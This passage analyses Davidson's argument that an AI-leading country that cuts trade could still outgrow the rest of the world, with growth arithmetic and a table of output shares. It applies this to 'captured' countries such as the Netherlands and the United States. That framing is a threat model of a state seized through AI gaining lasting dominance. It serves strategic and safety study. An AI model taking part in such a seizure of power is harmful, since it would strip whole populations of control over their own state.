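Davidson argues in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (August 2025) that a large enough country might still win even if it lost this race. He considers a country that leads in AI and chooses to cut its trade, but the economics would be similar if other countries cut it off.

The argument assumes that growth speeds up as an economy gets bigger, because more output buys more robots and AI workers, which produce still more output. Suppose two economies have outputs of 60 and 40, and each grows 1 percent a year for every unit of its output. The larger one's share of total output rises from 60 percent to 69 percent after one year and 86 percent after a year and a half. If both grew at the same constant rate, its share would stay at 60 percent.

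Davidson grants that no country could make chips alone without a "massive short-term productivity hit". In his illustration, the United States has more than half of world output when trade ends, and output everywhere falls to a third of its previous level. The United States still has more than half, so it goes on to outgrow the rest of the world. If its economy is doubling every year or faster, it makes up the loss quickly. The United States could also avoid most of the loss by withdrawing from trade gradually or by using the threat of withdrawal to get better terms.

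This depends on starting with more than half of world output. Davidson notes that the United States has only about a quarter, and that the other countries could form a trading bloc and outgrow it. But AI could raise the American share first. Britain's share grew eightfold during the industrial revolution, and Davidson thinks a similar change would take the United States to about 70 percent.

The equal loss on both sides is a generous assumption for a small country, which loses nearly all its trading partners while each of them loses only one. These examples show how much it matters:

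| Country's share before the cutoff | Its output falls to | Outside output falls to | Its share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | One third | One third | 60% |
| 60% | One third | One half | 50% |
| 25% | One third | One third | 25% |
| 25% | One third | Four fifths | 12% |
| 1% | One third | 99% or more | 0.3% |

A captured Netherlands, in the last row, could not outgrow its rivals this way, and neither could Taiwan or South Korea. China starts with less than a fifth of world output. If any of these four countries suffered a threefold loss, it would permanently fall behind relative to its rivals unless its AI was far better than they were at research or could copy them.

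The United States is a harder case because its share depends on the measure. It has about a quarter of world output but nearly three quarters of AI compute. If AI labour becomes the main source of growth, compute may be the better measure, and a captured United States would begin well past Davidson's threshold. In the earlier example, its share would fall below half after about 14 months, so it would have to turn its lead in compute into factories, robots and chips before then. In Binder's model, the first doubling of energy takes 2.4 years, even with equipment running day and night and no construction delays.

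Davidson's greatest doubt about his own argument is that countries that fall behind can copy the leader. They can steal designs, train their AI on the leader's output, and take apart any chip or robot they manage to buy. In an embargo, outside states could copy the captured country's inventions, and the captured country, which would be behind in lithography, could copy ASML's. China's EUV prototype shows that such copying began well before any AI could do it.
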